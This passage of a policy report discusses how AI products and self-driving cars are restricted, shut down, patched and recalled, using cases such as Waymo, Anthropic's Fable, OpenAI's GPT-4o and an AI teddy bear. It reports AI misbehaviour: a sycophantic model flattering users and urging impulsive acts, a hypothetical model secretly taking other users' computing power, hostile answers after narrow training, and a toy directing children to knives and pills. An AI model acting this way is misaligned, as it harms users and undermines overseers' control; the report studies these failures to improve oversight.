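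| Limits on capabilities: filter outputs, shorten conversations, reduce autonomy | One kind of output or action | Minutes for an existing switch, days or weeks for a new filter | People whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones lose answers |
| Limits on uses: ban high-stakes applications, cut off outside tools | Harm in one setting | As fast as the provider can find out what its customers do | Deployers in that field may lose a whole product |
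| Shutdown | All harm from the provider's own copies | Hours | Everyone loses the service |

The right restriction depends on how the harm arises. A cap on requests would slow down someone producing disinformation in bulk, but it would not protect a person who asks a chatbot about a medication dose once a year. Blocking particular users would not protect that person either, since any user can receive the dangerous answer. If the chatbot fails only late in long conversations, resetting each conversation after a certain number of messages might prevent most of the harm with little disruption.

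O'Brien and colleagues count further training among the capability limits. Training that removes a dangerous behaviour is a patch in the sense used here, but they point out that training on human feedback may steer a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. Their shutdown category includes taking the model off the market, cutting the power to the computers running it, destroying it, and keeping it offline until independent reviewers approve its return. A company may also have to withdraw earlier versions if nobody knows whether they share the defect.

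A shutdown prevents more harm than a restriction, so it can look like the safer choice. However, the relevant comparison is between the extra harm it prevents and the extra loss it causes. In the earlier example, sending questions about doses to a pharmacist prevented 90% of the expected harm. Shutting down the chatbot would prevent the other 10%, which is

0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.06 poisonings a day,

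or about one every 17 days. Against this, the company must set the loss of every other use of the chatbot. If the restriction stopped only 30% of the harm, a shutdown would prevent another 0.42 poisonings a day and would be much easier to justify.

### Waymo's cars leave the freeway twice

Waymo owns its whole fleet and can restrict it without asking anyone. Its filings for a June 2026 recall describe two such restrictions. On 11 April a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five similar events followed on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next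 day.

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, the remedy was still under development, and NHTSA's 17 June version of Waymo's report describes it only in general terms. Waymo had completed the repair by the 2 July version. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car if it may be inside one. Waymo restricted the service one day after the May incidents and finished repairing the fleet six weeks after them.

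Waymo's cars again entered closed freeway lanes after every car in the June recall had received the remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, a total of 11 in 40 days. The June filing lists at least 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The fleet had grown in the meantime, and without figures for freeway mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate per mile fell.

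From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a DMV spokesman, who said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections made after 18 May. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another, a car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Reports differ on the date of the Burlingame incident. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, puts it on 5 November, while KQED's report of 17 November places it in the previous week, which would fit the three incidents on 9 November.

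The DMV has no authority outside California, but a software defect can affect cars in other states. Waymo also offered freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that on 17 November, six days after the order took effect, Waymo announced that it had restricted those too. Two days later it filed two recalls with NHTSA, each of which appears to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to follow police directions properly at intersections, and Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on that remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

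The restriction has so far been more dependable than the repair for the closed-lane defect. A driverless car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever causes the defect. The restriction also disrupts passengers little, since Waymo still runs on city streets and a passenger in a hurry can call another taxi. But it may shift some of the risk to those streets, because trips that would have used the freeway now pass pedestrians and cyclists.

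In June, Waymo decided when its cars were ready to return. In November, the DMV took over that decision in California. It wants evidence that the system reliably detects construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no date. This test is stricter and better than June's because Waymo can't pass it just by installing new software on every car.

### Nineteen days without Fable

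The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, described in the last section, began as a restriction on foreign users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls in a letter of 12 June 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

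Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. He received his last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 (Willison, 2026). Although the order took effect at once, his access lasted more than four and a half hours after it arrived.

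In Anthropic's own apps, new conversations then opened with another model, either the user's chosen default or the older Claude Opus 4.8, while existing Fable conversations ended with an error. Deployers' software also received errors, and Anthropic told deployers to switch their products to another Claude model, as 9to5Mac reported. Because this happened on a Friday night, a deployer without an automatic fallback may have had to find an engineer over the weekend.

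Fable had been available for three days, and the damage would probably have been worse a year after release. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier models, Microsoft's Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, which lasted three days. Neither was available long enough for many other products to depend on it. The researchers worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once others have built on it.

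On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The government had not published any conditions for the company to meet.

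Anthropic replaced the shutdown of Fable with a filter that limits how people can use the model, and left the disputed ability in place. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The new filter blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also stops more harmless coding requests than before, so the limit mainly affects programmers.

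It is harder to establish whether the shutdown prevented any harm. Anthropic tested other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that every one could write the same exploit code. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used another model, and *e*, the share of the harm that the measure prevented, was close to zero. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government may have had evidence that it did not publish. But the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

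### The harm that withdrawal does

Fable's users could switch to a similar model, but people attached to a particular system may not accept a substitute, even a more capable one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users protested, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access again. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that is still hundreds of thousands of people in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

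In both removals, OpenAI was replacing an old product rather than recalling it. But GPT-4o also had a reputation for flattering its users, and several families were suing OpenAI over suicides they linked to the chatbot. The people most attached to a system like this may include those it harms most. A sudden cut-off could be dangerous for them, while a long notice period would expose them to the harm for longer. A supplier could restrict the harmful behaviour at once and give notice only of the final shutdown, although users may experience the restriction as a loss too.

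That happened at Replika, an app that offers an AI companion. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role play. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied the reaction and found that many users felt their companion had become someone else. Those users were more likely to mourn the companion and to value the new version less. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Users' grief belongs in the cost of the measure, *c*, even though it is not a physical injury and the most upset users are the most likely to post about it. A company that counts only lost subscriptions will set *c* too low.

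Shutting down the software that runs a device can leave the owner without a working device. Humane sold its AI Pin, a wearable assistant, for $699. In February 2025 it sold most of its assets to HP, gave owners ten days' notice and switched off the service, offering refunds only to recent buyers. Embodied, which made an $800 robot companion for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing and that the robot would probably stop working. Both shutdowns were for commercial reasons, but a safety shutdown would leave owners in the same position. US vehicle law requires a carmaker that cannot repair a defective car to replace it or refund its price, less depreciation. A supplier that disables a device for safety should owe the owner a similar remedy.

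Withdrawal is hardest when deployers or patients have no substitute. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could break products built on it and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Medical device makers have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers. When Philips recalled breathing machines in June 2021 because foam inside them could break down, it told people who used them for sleep apnoea to stop and consult a doctor. It told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop until they had spoken to one. For the second group, stopping could be deadlier than continuing to use a defective machine.

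The inequality in the last section covers this if *c* includes injuries. Suppose three million people a day use the dose chatbot, and one in a million avoids a serious injury because the chatbot tells them to go to hospital. Shutting it down would cause three serious injuries a day to prevent an expected 0.6 poisonings. A company can't make this calculation unless it knows what its deployers use the model for, so it has a good reason to ask them before anything goes wrong.

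### What to prepare, and when to restore service

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on a fallback with their safety-critical customers in advance and write it into the contract. The fallback may be an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator. A deployer should also send it a small share of real requests every week, because an untested backup may fail when it is needed. The contract should permit emergency restrictions and exempt them from any guarantee of uninterrupted service. Otherwise the provider faces a financial penalty for every hour it keeps a dangerous model offline.

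The fallback must also be free of the defect. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company shuts down a model that has secretly taken computing power from other users, and doesn't replace it with an earlier version until it has checked that version for the same behaviour. The Fable case shows how easy this is to overlook. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. This doesn't matter if Anthropic is right that the technique was harmless, but if the government was right, the fallback left part of the problem in place.

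Limits should come in stages, with a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for shutdown, because staff who see frequent false alarms learn to ignore the alerts. Some steps can be automatic. In the same imagined case, the system cuts off all but a short list of essential customers once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By five in the morning, the security team works out that someone is tampering with the model's requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader orders a full shutdown under a plan they approved earlier. A named decision-maker therefore needs a deputy available at every hour of the day, with the authority to order a full shutdown. Toyota extended similar authority to every worker on its production lines, where anyone could pull a cord to stop the line.

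The supplier should write down a condition for restoring service that is as specific as the one for restricting it, and do so before commercial pressure builds. Installing a patch is not enough, as Waymo's return to the freeways in June showed. For the dose chatbot, the condition might be that the rate of dangerous answers has fallen from one in 10,000 to below one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need to ask about 300,000 relevant questions without getting a single dangerous answer (3 ÷ 0.00001).

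The company can collect those answers without putting anyone at risk. While users see only the advice to ask a pharmacist, the patched model can draft answers to their questions and store them for checking. Waymo does something similar when it tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A service that receives a million questions about medicines a day would have enough drafts within hours, but no team of pharmacists could read 300,000 of them quickly. A second program would have to sort the drafts first, and pharmacists would need to read a random sample of those it passed, in case it missed the same errors as the model.

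If the drafts pass, the company can restore the function to 1% of users. At the old rate, that group would receive about one dangerous answer a day instead of 100, so even a failed patch would do limited harm while staff kept checking. Deployers with no substitute have a claim to early access, provided someone qualified reviews each answer before anyone acts on it. If no version meets the condition, the function should stay off, and the company should tell deployers that the restriction is permanent so they can stop waiting and build something else.

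## Fixing the behaviour by remote update

To safely restore a function it has restricted, the supplier has to change the system's behaviour. It can do this over a network if the system is a hosted model or a connected car. Carmakers have repaired vehicles this way for years, and the results are public because American law treats many of these repairs as recalls.

### Recalls without a workshop

On 19 September 2022 Tesla reported that the power windows in 1,096,762 of its cars could pinch someone before reversing, which breached a federal safety standard. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall lists an over-the-air update as the remedy. In such a repair, the maker writes and tests corrected software. The car downloads it, installs it while parked and reports the new version number to the maker.

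A software update installs quickly, but the fix has to be written first. Tesla began sending out the corrected software on 15 February 2023, about five months after it reported the defect, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Enhance Automatic Window Reversal System*. It began sending letters to owners on 31 March.

Raviv (2025) points out in *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* that a carmaker recalling cars to fix a defect must notify owners by first-class post, even if every car already has the new software. Some owners learn of the defect only from this letter. Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, explains that whether a recall is needed depends on what the update fixes, not on how it is delivered. An update needs a recall if it corrects a safety defect or a breach of a safety standard, but not if it only improves the entertainment screen. He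 suggests that makers treat doubtful cases as recalls and record their reasons either way.

In October 2021, NHTSA told Tesla that any maker whose update mitigates a safety defect must also file a recall notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). Tesla had sent its cars an update that helped Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, recognise parked emergency vehicles, but it had not filed a recall. Without the filing, the public gets no description of the defect and no count of repaired cars, and NHTSA has little information for judging whether the repair worked. Chatbot providers in the United States patch their models without any such filing.

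Remote remedies have become common. Raviv counts five over-the-air recalls in 2020 and 24 in 2024. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) shows that the number of vehicles in recalls remedied at least partly over the air rose from 1.96 million in 2021 to 6.79 million in 2024, then fell to 4.40 million in 2025, about 15% of all vehicles recalled that year. Tesla accounted for three-quarters of the 2024 total, but Ford accounted for more than half of the 2025 total, so the method is no longer confined mainly to Tesla.

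NHTSA does not publish a separate completion rate for remote remedies, so individual recalls have to be compared instead. Tesla's window recall, which it repaired over the air, was 99.3% complete after eight quarters, according to NHTSA's list for 2025. The average for all vehicle recalls that began in 2024 was 73.4%. On the same list, Tesla's recall of 362,758 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" software, also repaired over the air, reached 96.5%. Its recall of 3,470 cars for loose rear-seat bolts, which needed a workshop, reached 74.3%.

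Some of the difference comes from the age of the cars. The oldest cars in the window recall were from model year 2017, and owners of new cars respond better to any recall. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) puts the usual completion rate for cars up to three years old at about 87%. NHTSA also warns against comparing recalls, because parts shortages hold some back. That warning matters less here, because software updates don't depend on a supply of parts, which is one of the reasons for using them.

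The update did not reach every car. At the end of 2024, 7,556 cars in the window recall still lacked it, and 6,479 still lacked it a year later, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V702* (2026). Tesla had not subtracted any cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, so some of these are probably wrecks.

NHTSA nevertheless includes over-the-air remedies in its definition of a high-risk recall, alongside air bags, school buses and recalls of more than 150,000 light vehicles. It doesn't explain why, but one reason may be that an update can alter the brakes or steering of a whole fleet at once, a danger NHTSA has warned manufacturers about. Another may be security, because anyone who breaks into the update system can reach the same fleet. NHTSA uses the definition to find high-risk recalls with low completion rates and press manufacturers to raise them. Over-the-air recalls seldom have low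 completion rates, so this monitoring will rarely pick out an update that doesn't work.

### Five ways to patch a language model

A chatbot developer has more choices than a carmaker because it can change the model or the software around it. The rollback time in the table is OpenAI's own figure, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Patch | What it changes | Time to reach users | Side effects | Can the provider undo it? |
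|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The standing instructions, not the weights | Minutes to hours | The model may apply an instruction too widely, or lose track of it in a long conversation | Yes, by restoring the old text |
| Input or output filter | A separate program around the model | Minutes for an existing filter, days or weeks for a new one | Blocks some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones | Yes, by switching it off |
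| Rollback | The whole model, which returns to an earlier version | About a day | Recent improvements disappear and older defects return | Yes, by restoring the newer version |
| Further training | The weights | Days to weeks | Answers on unrelated subjects may change | Only by rolling back to a saved copy |
| Replacement model | Everything | Weeks to months | New defects and a different style; deployers must test their products again | Yes, while the old model still runs |

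The system prompt is the quickest part of a deployed AI system to change because it is ordinary text. Suppose the developer of the dose chatbot adds the line "Send all questions about doses to a pharmacist". The model might then refer a gardener's question about fertiliser doses to a pharmacist, but still answer a user who asks how many tablets are "too many" without using the word "dose". The developer can reword the line within minutes, but each new wording needs testing.

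A few lines of instructions can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour, for better or worse. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages after the company added instructions, including one that told it not to be afraid of offending people. The instructions were active for about 16 hours. xAI could remove them without retraining the model because the fault lay outside its weights.

A filter is more predictable, since it does not depend on the model following an instruction. It is also separate from the model, so the developer can tune it without changing any other answers. However, the filter has to detect the harm from the text alone. A filter for dangerous doses has to compare the dose with the safe dose, which may depend on the patient's age, weight and other medicines.

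Further training can in principle correct the tendency itself, although any of these patches may hide a fault without removing it. Training in the opposite direction won't restore the earlier model, so the developer has to keep the old weights and enough computing capacity to put them back into service.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented patch to a chatbot is OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

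The fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. OpenAI updates a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the new signal helped to weaken the main one, which had kept flattery in check. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data may also have contributed.

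Before its release, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers who talked with it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against the favourable results and released the model.

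The A/B test was unlikely to catch this defect, because people who enjoy flattery tend to rate a flattering model highly, so the defect would raise the score. The same problem arises whenever a harmful answer pleases the person who receives it, as a wrong dose might if the model states it confidently.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded from the weekend's results that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The first correction came about two days after the update had reached everyone, and the rollback was complete about four days after. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so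 even this quick response left time for a vast number of conversations.

OpenAI sensibly applied the fast, partial fix first, a new prompt, and then the slower, more complete one, a rollback. It wrote that the prompt mitigated much of the harm but published no measurement, so the prompt's effectiveness is unknown. The rollback removed everything the update had added, including fresher data and other intended improvements, but it could not remove any sycophancy that was there before the update. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

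The company had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes, add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. These reforms are reasonable, but most add checks for a fault that users have already found.

### The cost of fixing one fault at a time

OpenAI could fix the fault by restoring the previous version because a single update had introduced it. Many other faults are present in a model from the start, so there is no better version to restore and the developer has to patch them as reports come in. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model to work out how long this patching takes.

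Suppose an AI system has M faults, each in a different kind of situation. In every round, users run into one of these M situations, and all are equally likely. If the system still fails there, the developer tries a patch, which works with probability p. Once the developer has fixed r faults, M − r remain, so the chance that the next round removes another is

p × (M − r)/M.

The average wait for an event is one divided by its probability, which here gives M/(p(M − r)) rounds. Adding up the waits from the first fault (r = 0) to the last (r = M − 1) gives the expected total:

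(M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/M).

With 100 faults and a 50% chance of success per attempt, the sum of fractions is about 5.19 and the total is about 1,037 rounds. The developer attempts a repair in only 200 of these, since each fault needs two attempts on average. In the other 837, users meet a situation that the developer has already fixed. The first 50 faults take about 138 rounds, but the last one takes 200. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after the collector who keeps getting duplicates while waiting for the last few coupons.

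These rounds count only situations in which the original system would have failed. If such situations make up one conversation in 1,000, it takes about a million conversations to produce 1,037 of them. Users of a popular chatbot have that many in a day, so its developer will spend most of the time on the 200 repairs. For a robot or a driverless car, the wait for rare situations could matter more, and each one may involve an accident.

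Chang and colleagues also calculate the backlog of faults that the developer has seen but not yet fixed. In their model, a developer whose patch fails moves on to the next report and tries again only when the same fault reappears. With 100 initial faults and p = 0.5, the backlog peaks at about 25 after some 138 rounds. A developer that kept working on a known fault would have a shorter backlog, but new reports would have to wait.

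Their alternative is to repair groups of related faults together. Suppose the 100 faults come from ten underlying weaknesses, and a patch aimed at a whole weakness succeeds 25% of the time. Replacing M with 10 and p with 0.25 gives about 117 rounds, roughly a ninth of the original total, even though each attempt is half as likely to work. If the dose chatbot gives a wrong paracetamol dose for a small child, the developer would do better to test every medicine whose dose depends on body weight and train the model on the whole group than to correct that one answer.

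The paper's main example comes from driving. In 2023 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, and the Tesla's driver died. Chang and colleagues infer from the lack of later reports that Tesla patched this situation. In 2025 a Tesla failed to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, which they regard as the same weakness, a failure to react properly to a stationary public vehicle with people nearby. This evidence is thin, because nobody outside Tesla knows what the company patched and the school bus incident was a staged demonstration with child-sized dummies. The 2023 crash is more informative because Tesla had already tried, in a 2021 update, to make Autopilot better at recognising parked emergency vehicles. That update did not remove the danger, although one crash can't show how much it helped.

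The figure of 1,037 depends on several assumptions. Some real faults are more likely than others, which makes the total wait longer because the rarest faults take so long to appear. But the developer will meet the common faults first, so most of the harm may disappear early. Handling many reports in each round shortens the process, though according to the paper it doesn't change the main comparison. The formula also assumes that someone notices each failure, which was a poor assumption for flattery.

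Patches can create new faults, which then need patches of their own. If one successful patch in five creates a new fault, repairing 100 faults creates 20 more, repairing those creates another four, and so on, so the developer needs about 125 successful patches in all. If each patch created one new fault on average, the work would never end.

Grouping faults does not always help. Chang and colleagues accept that fixing faults one by one may be good enough when the faults are few and can be listed, when they have little in common, or when a broader repair is far harder. An urgent fault needs a targeted patch immediately. The broader repair can follow, and a developer should plan for it as soon as two reports look alike.

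### When a patch breaks something else

The GPT-4o update is one example of an improvement that caused harm elsewhere, and researchers have found others by testing models before and after a change. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The June version answered 5% of a set of sensitive questions, down from 21%, which is the kind of change a safety patch is meant to produce. Over the same period, the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The code itself may not have become worse. The June version often put formatting marks around it, which look tidy on a screen but cause an error when software runs the answer unedited.

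OpenAI had made many changes to training at once, so that comparison could not link each effect to a particular change. A controlled experiment in 2025 gives stronger evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread. Jan Betley and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security weaknesses. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. The 20% figure does not apply to patches, which teach good behaviour rather than bad, but a developer still cannot assume that training on medicines will affect only answers about medicines.

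Side effects are easier to find when a patch doesn't change the model's weights. Anthropic's new filter for Fable blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one, and the company could see this by running ordinary requests through the filter. When a developer trains the model further, nobody knows in advance which subjects to check. The developer can at least keep permanent tests for every fault it has fixed and every task its customers rely on, and run them all on each new version. These tests will catch old faults that return, but not a new kind of fault like the one OpenAI had in April 2025.

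Frequent patching therefore has drawbacks even when each patch costs little. Chang and colleagues note that every retraining could break something and makes more work for the people who test and approve releases. Combining several repairs in one release reduces the number of rounds of testing, but makes it harder to tell which repair did the damage if the release goes wrong.

### Why updates go out in stages

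On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches Windows computers for signs of attack. About 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not run long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to go to them and delete a file by hand.

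CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But the faulty file contained only new data for detecting attacks, and the company sent such files to everyone at once after an automated check. The check had a bug, and even customers who had chosen to stay on an older version received the file. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages too and gave customers more control over when they arrive.

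If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of the 8.5 million computers it crashed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. AI developers should be just as careful when changing system prompts and filters, which can easily seem like mere settings. OpenAI concluded from its own update that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

A staged release protects people only if somebody notices the problem before the next stage. A crashed computer is obvious, but a wrong dose is easy to miss. OpenAI's A/B test was a small first stage, and it gave a reassuring result. Suppose the dose chatbot receives a million questions a day and a bad patch raises the rate of dangerous answers from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The 1% of users with the new version would get about ten dangerous answers a day instead of one. The developer will see the increase only if it is checking answers for that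 harm.

Staging also exposes users to danger for longer when the old version is the dangerous one. If the chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers a day and the patch would prevent 90% of them, each day spent at 1% of users allows about 89 dangerous answers that an immediate release would have prevented. This is a poor reason to skip the stages, because the developer can protect everyone with a restriction in the meantime. OpenAI did something similar when it changed the prompt first and then took a day to complete the rollback.

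### Customers who stay on a fixed version

ChatGPT's users received both of OpenAI's corrections without doing anything. Deployers whose products use a fixed version of a model can easily miss a patch, because they keep the old weights until they switch versions. They also don't receive a new system prompt added to the provider's own chatbot, since they usually write their own. However, staying on an older fixed version can also protect a deployer from a new fault, as it would have with the April update.

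The one patch that reaches everybody is a filter, which the provider can put in front of all its models, including the old versions, without changing any weights. This is the best first step for defects that a filter can recognise.

For other defects, the provider must decide whether to make customers move to a newer version. The main reason to require the move is that the people at risk did not choose the version and usually cannot find out which one they are using. Suppose a deployer's health app receives 50,000 questions about doses a day, and its old version gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000. With 60 days' notice, the app would give about 300 more dangerous answers before the old version was withdrawn. Some deployers won't read the notice. Another reason is that a provider running ten old versions must test every filter against each of them.

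The provider of a hosted model can switch off the old version at any time. Carmakers have no comparable power over recalled vehicles. NHTSA notes that it cannot force owners to have them repaired, and a carmaker can't lawfully tow away the car of an owner who ignores its recall letters.

Deployers have good reasons to resist updates. They chose a fixed version so that their product would not change without warning, and they may have spent months testing it. The new version could introduce faults that matter more in their setting than the one it removes. A company whose software automatically runs code written by GPT-4 would have found that most of the June 2023 version's answers failed, even if that version was safer. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed customers' computers even where they had chosen to stay on an older version. Some deployers may also not be exposed to the defect at all.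 For example, software that sorts invoices does not need a correction to answers about medicines.

The rule should depend on how serious the defect is. If a defect could kill or seriously injure people, the provider should immediately block the dangerous function in all versions and set a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, for deployers to leave the old version. Deployers should have both versions during that time so they can run the same requests through each and compare the answers. A deployer that wants to keep the old version longer should have to show that the defect cannot arise in its product, since it knows its users better than the provider does. For an error that users spot and can easily undo, ordinary notice is enough, and the provider should tell deployers exactly what changed so they know what to test.

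## Devices and downloaded weights that a remote fix cannot reach

A supplier can't remotely patch or switch off a device that never goes online, or a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer. Unlike a device, a copied file can't be returned to its maker, and the developer may not know who has it.

### When a device has to come back

Some devices are offline on purpose, such as a hospital monitor that staff keep off the network for security. Others lose their connection when the owner changes the wifi password. A technician can often bring the update on a memory stick, so these devices may need only a visit.

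A faulty sensor or chip needs new parts. If condensation fogs a delivery robot's camera, no update can recover a pedestrian the camera didn't capture. Software can still limit the danger until the repair, for instance by stopping the robot whenever the picture blurs. An update can also push owners to return a product. In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phones because the batteries could catch fire, and later sent the phones still in use in the United States an update that stopped them from charging. Verizon, a phone network, at first refused to pass the update on because customers whose phones wouldn't charge might be unable to call for help.

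If the maker has closed, there may be nobody to write an update or pay for a return. When Embodied was closing, it released OpenMoxie, software that lets owners keep using their Moxie robots through a computer at home. This helps only owners who are comfortable installing the software. To protect the others, a regulator could require makers of connected devices to carry insurance that pays for refunds if the company closes.

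Finally, there may be no safe version to install. The maker then owes the owner a refund, but the owner doesn't always have to return the device. In some recalls of household goods, owners cut the power cord and send the company a photograph instead. The maker of a connected AI device can disable it remotely and pay the refund without waiting for the owner to ship the device.

### Talking toys

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of three AI toys. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual fetishes at length. FoloToy suspended sales of all its products. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the bear by default, told PIRG it had suspended FoloToy's access, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*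 (2025). Landymore reported in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught* that FoloToy announced on 24 November that sales were resuming after "a full week of rigorous review", which RJ Cross of PIRG thought was rather short.

The pause in sales was a withdrawal and did nothing about the bears that families already owned. Some press reports, including eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, called the episode a recall. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes how the company tightened its content rules through a "cloud-based control layer" before it restored sales. Kumma's answers come over a network, so the change probably also reached the bears in homes. FoloToy mentions no refunds, returns or letters to owners.

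During the pause, those bears may have stopped talking when OpenAI cut off access, or FoloToy may have moved them to another model. Owners could choose the model on a website, and one alternative came from the French company Mistral. In PIRG's tests, the bear's directions to knives, pills and matches came from the Mistral model, so a bear switched to it could have remained dangerous. PIRG later retested Kumma and found it "better behaved". A remote patch was the right kind of remedy for this defect, but the company should also have told parents about the problem and offered them a refund.

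OpenAI's suspension is harder to assess. Soon after sales resumed, FoloToy's website offered two GPT-5.1 models. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore took this as a sign that access had been restored, but neither company confirmed it. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1, according to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy may have advertised a model it didn't have, or reached it through a new account. PIRG tried opening developer accounts with five AI companies, and only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes. Suspending a deployer is a weak restriction if the provider doesn't check who opens the next account.

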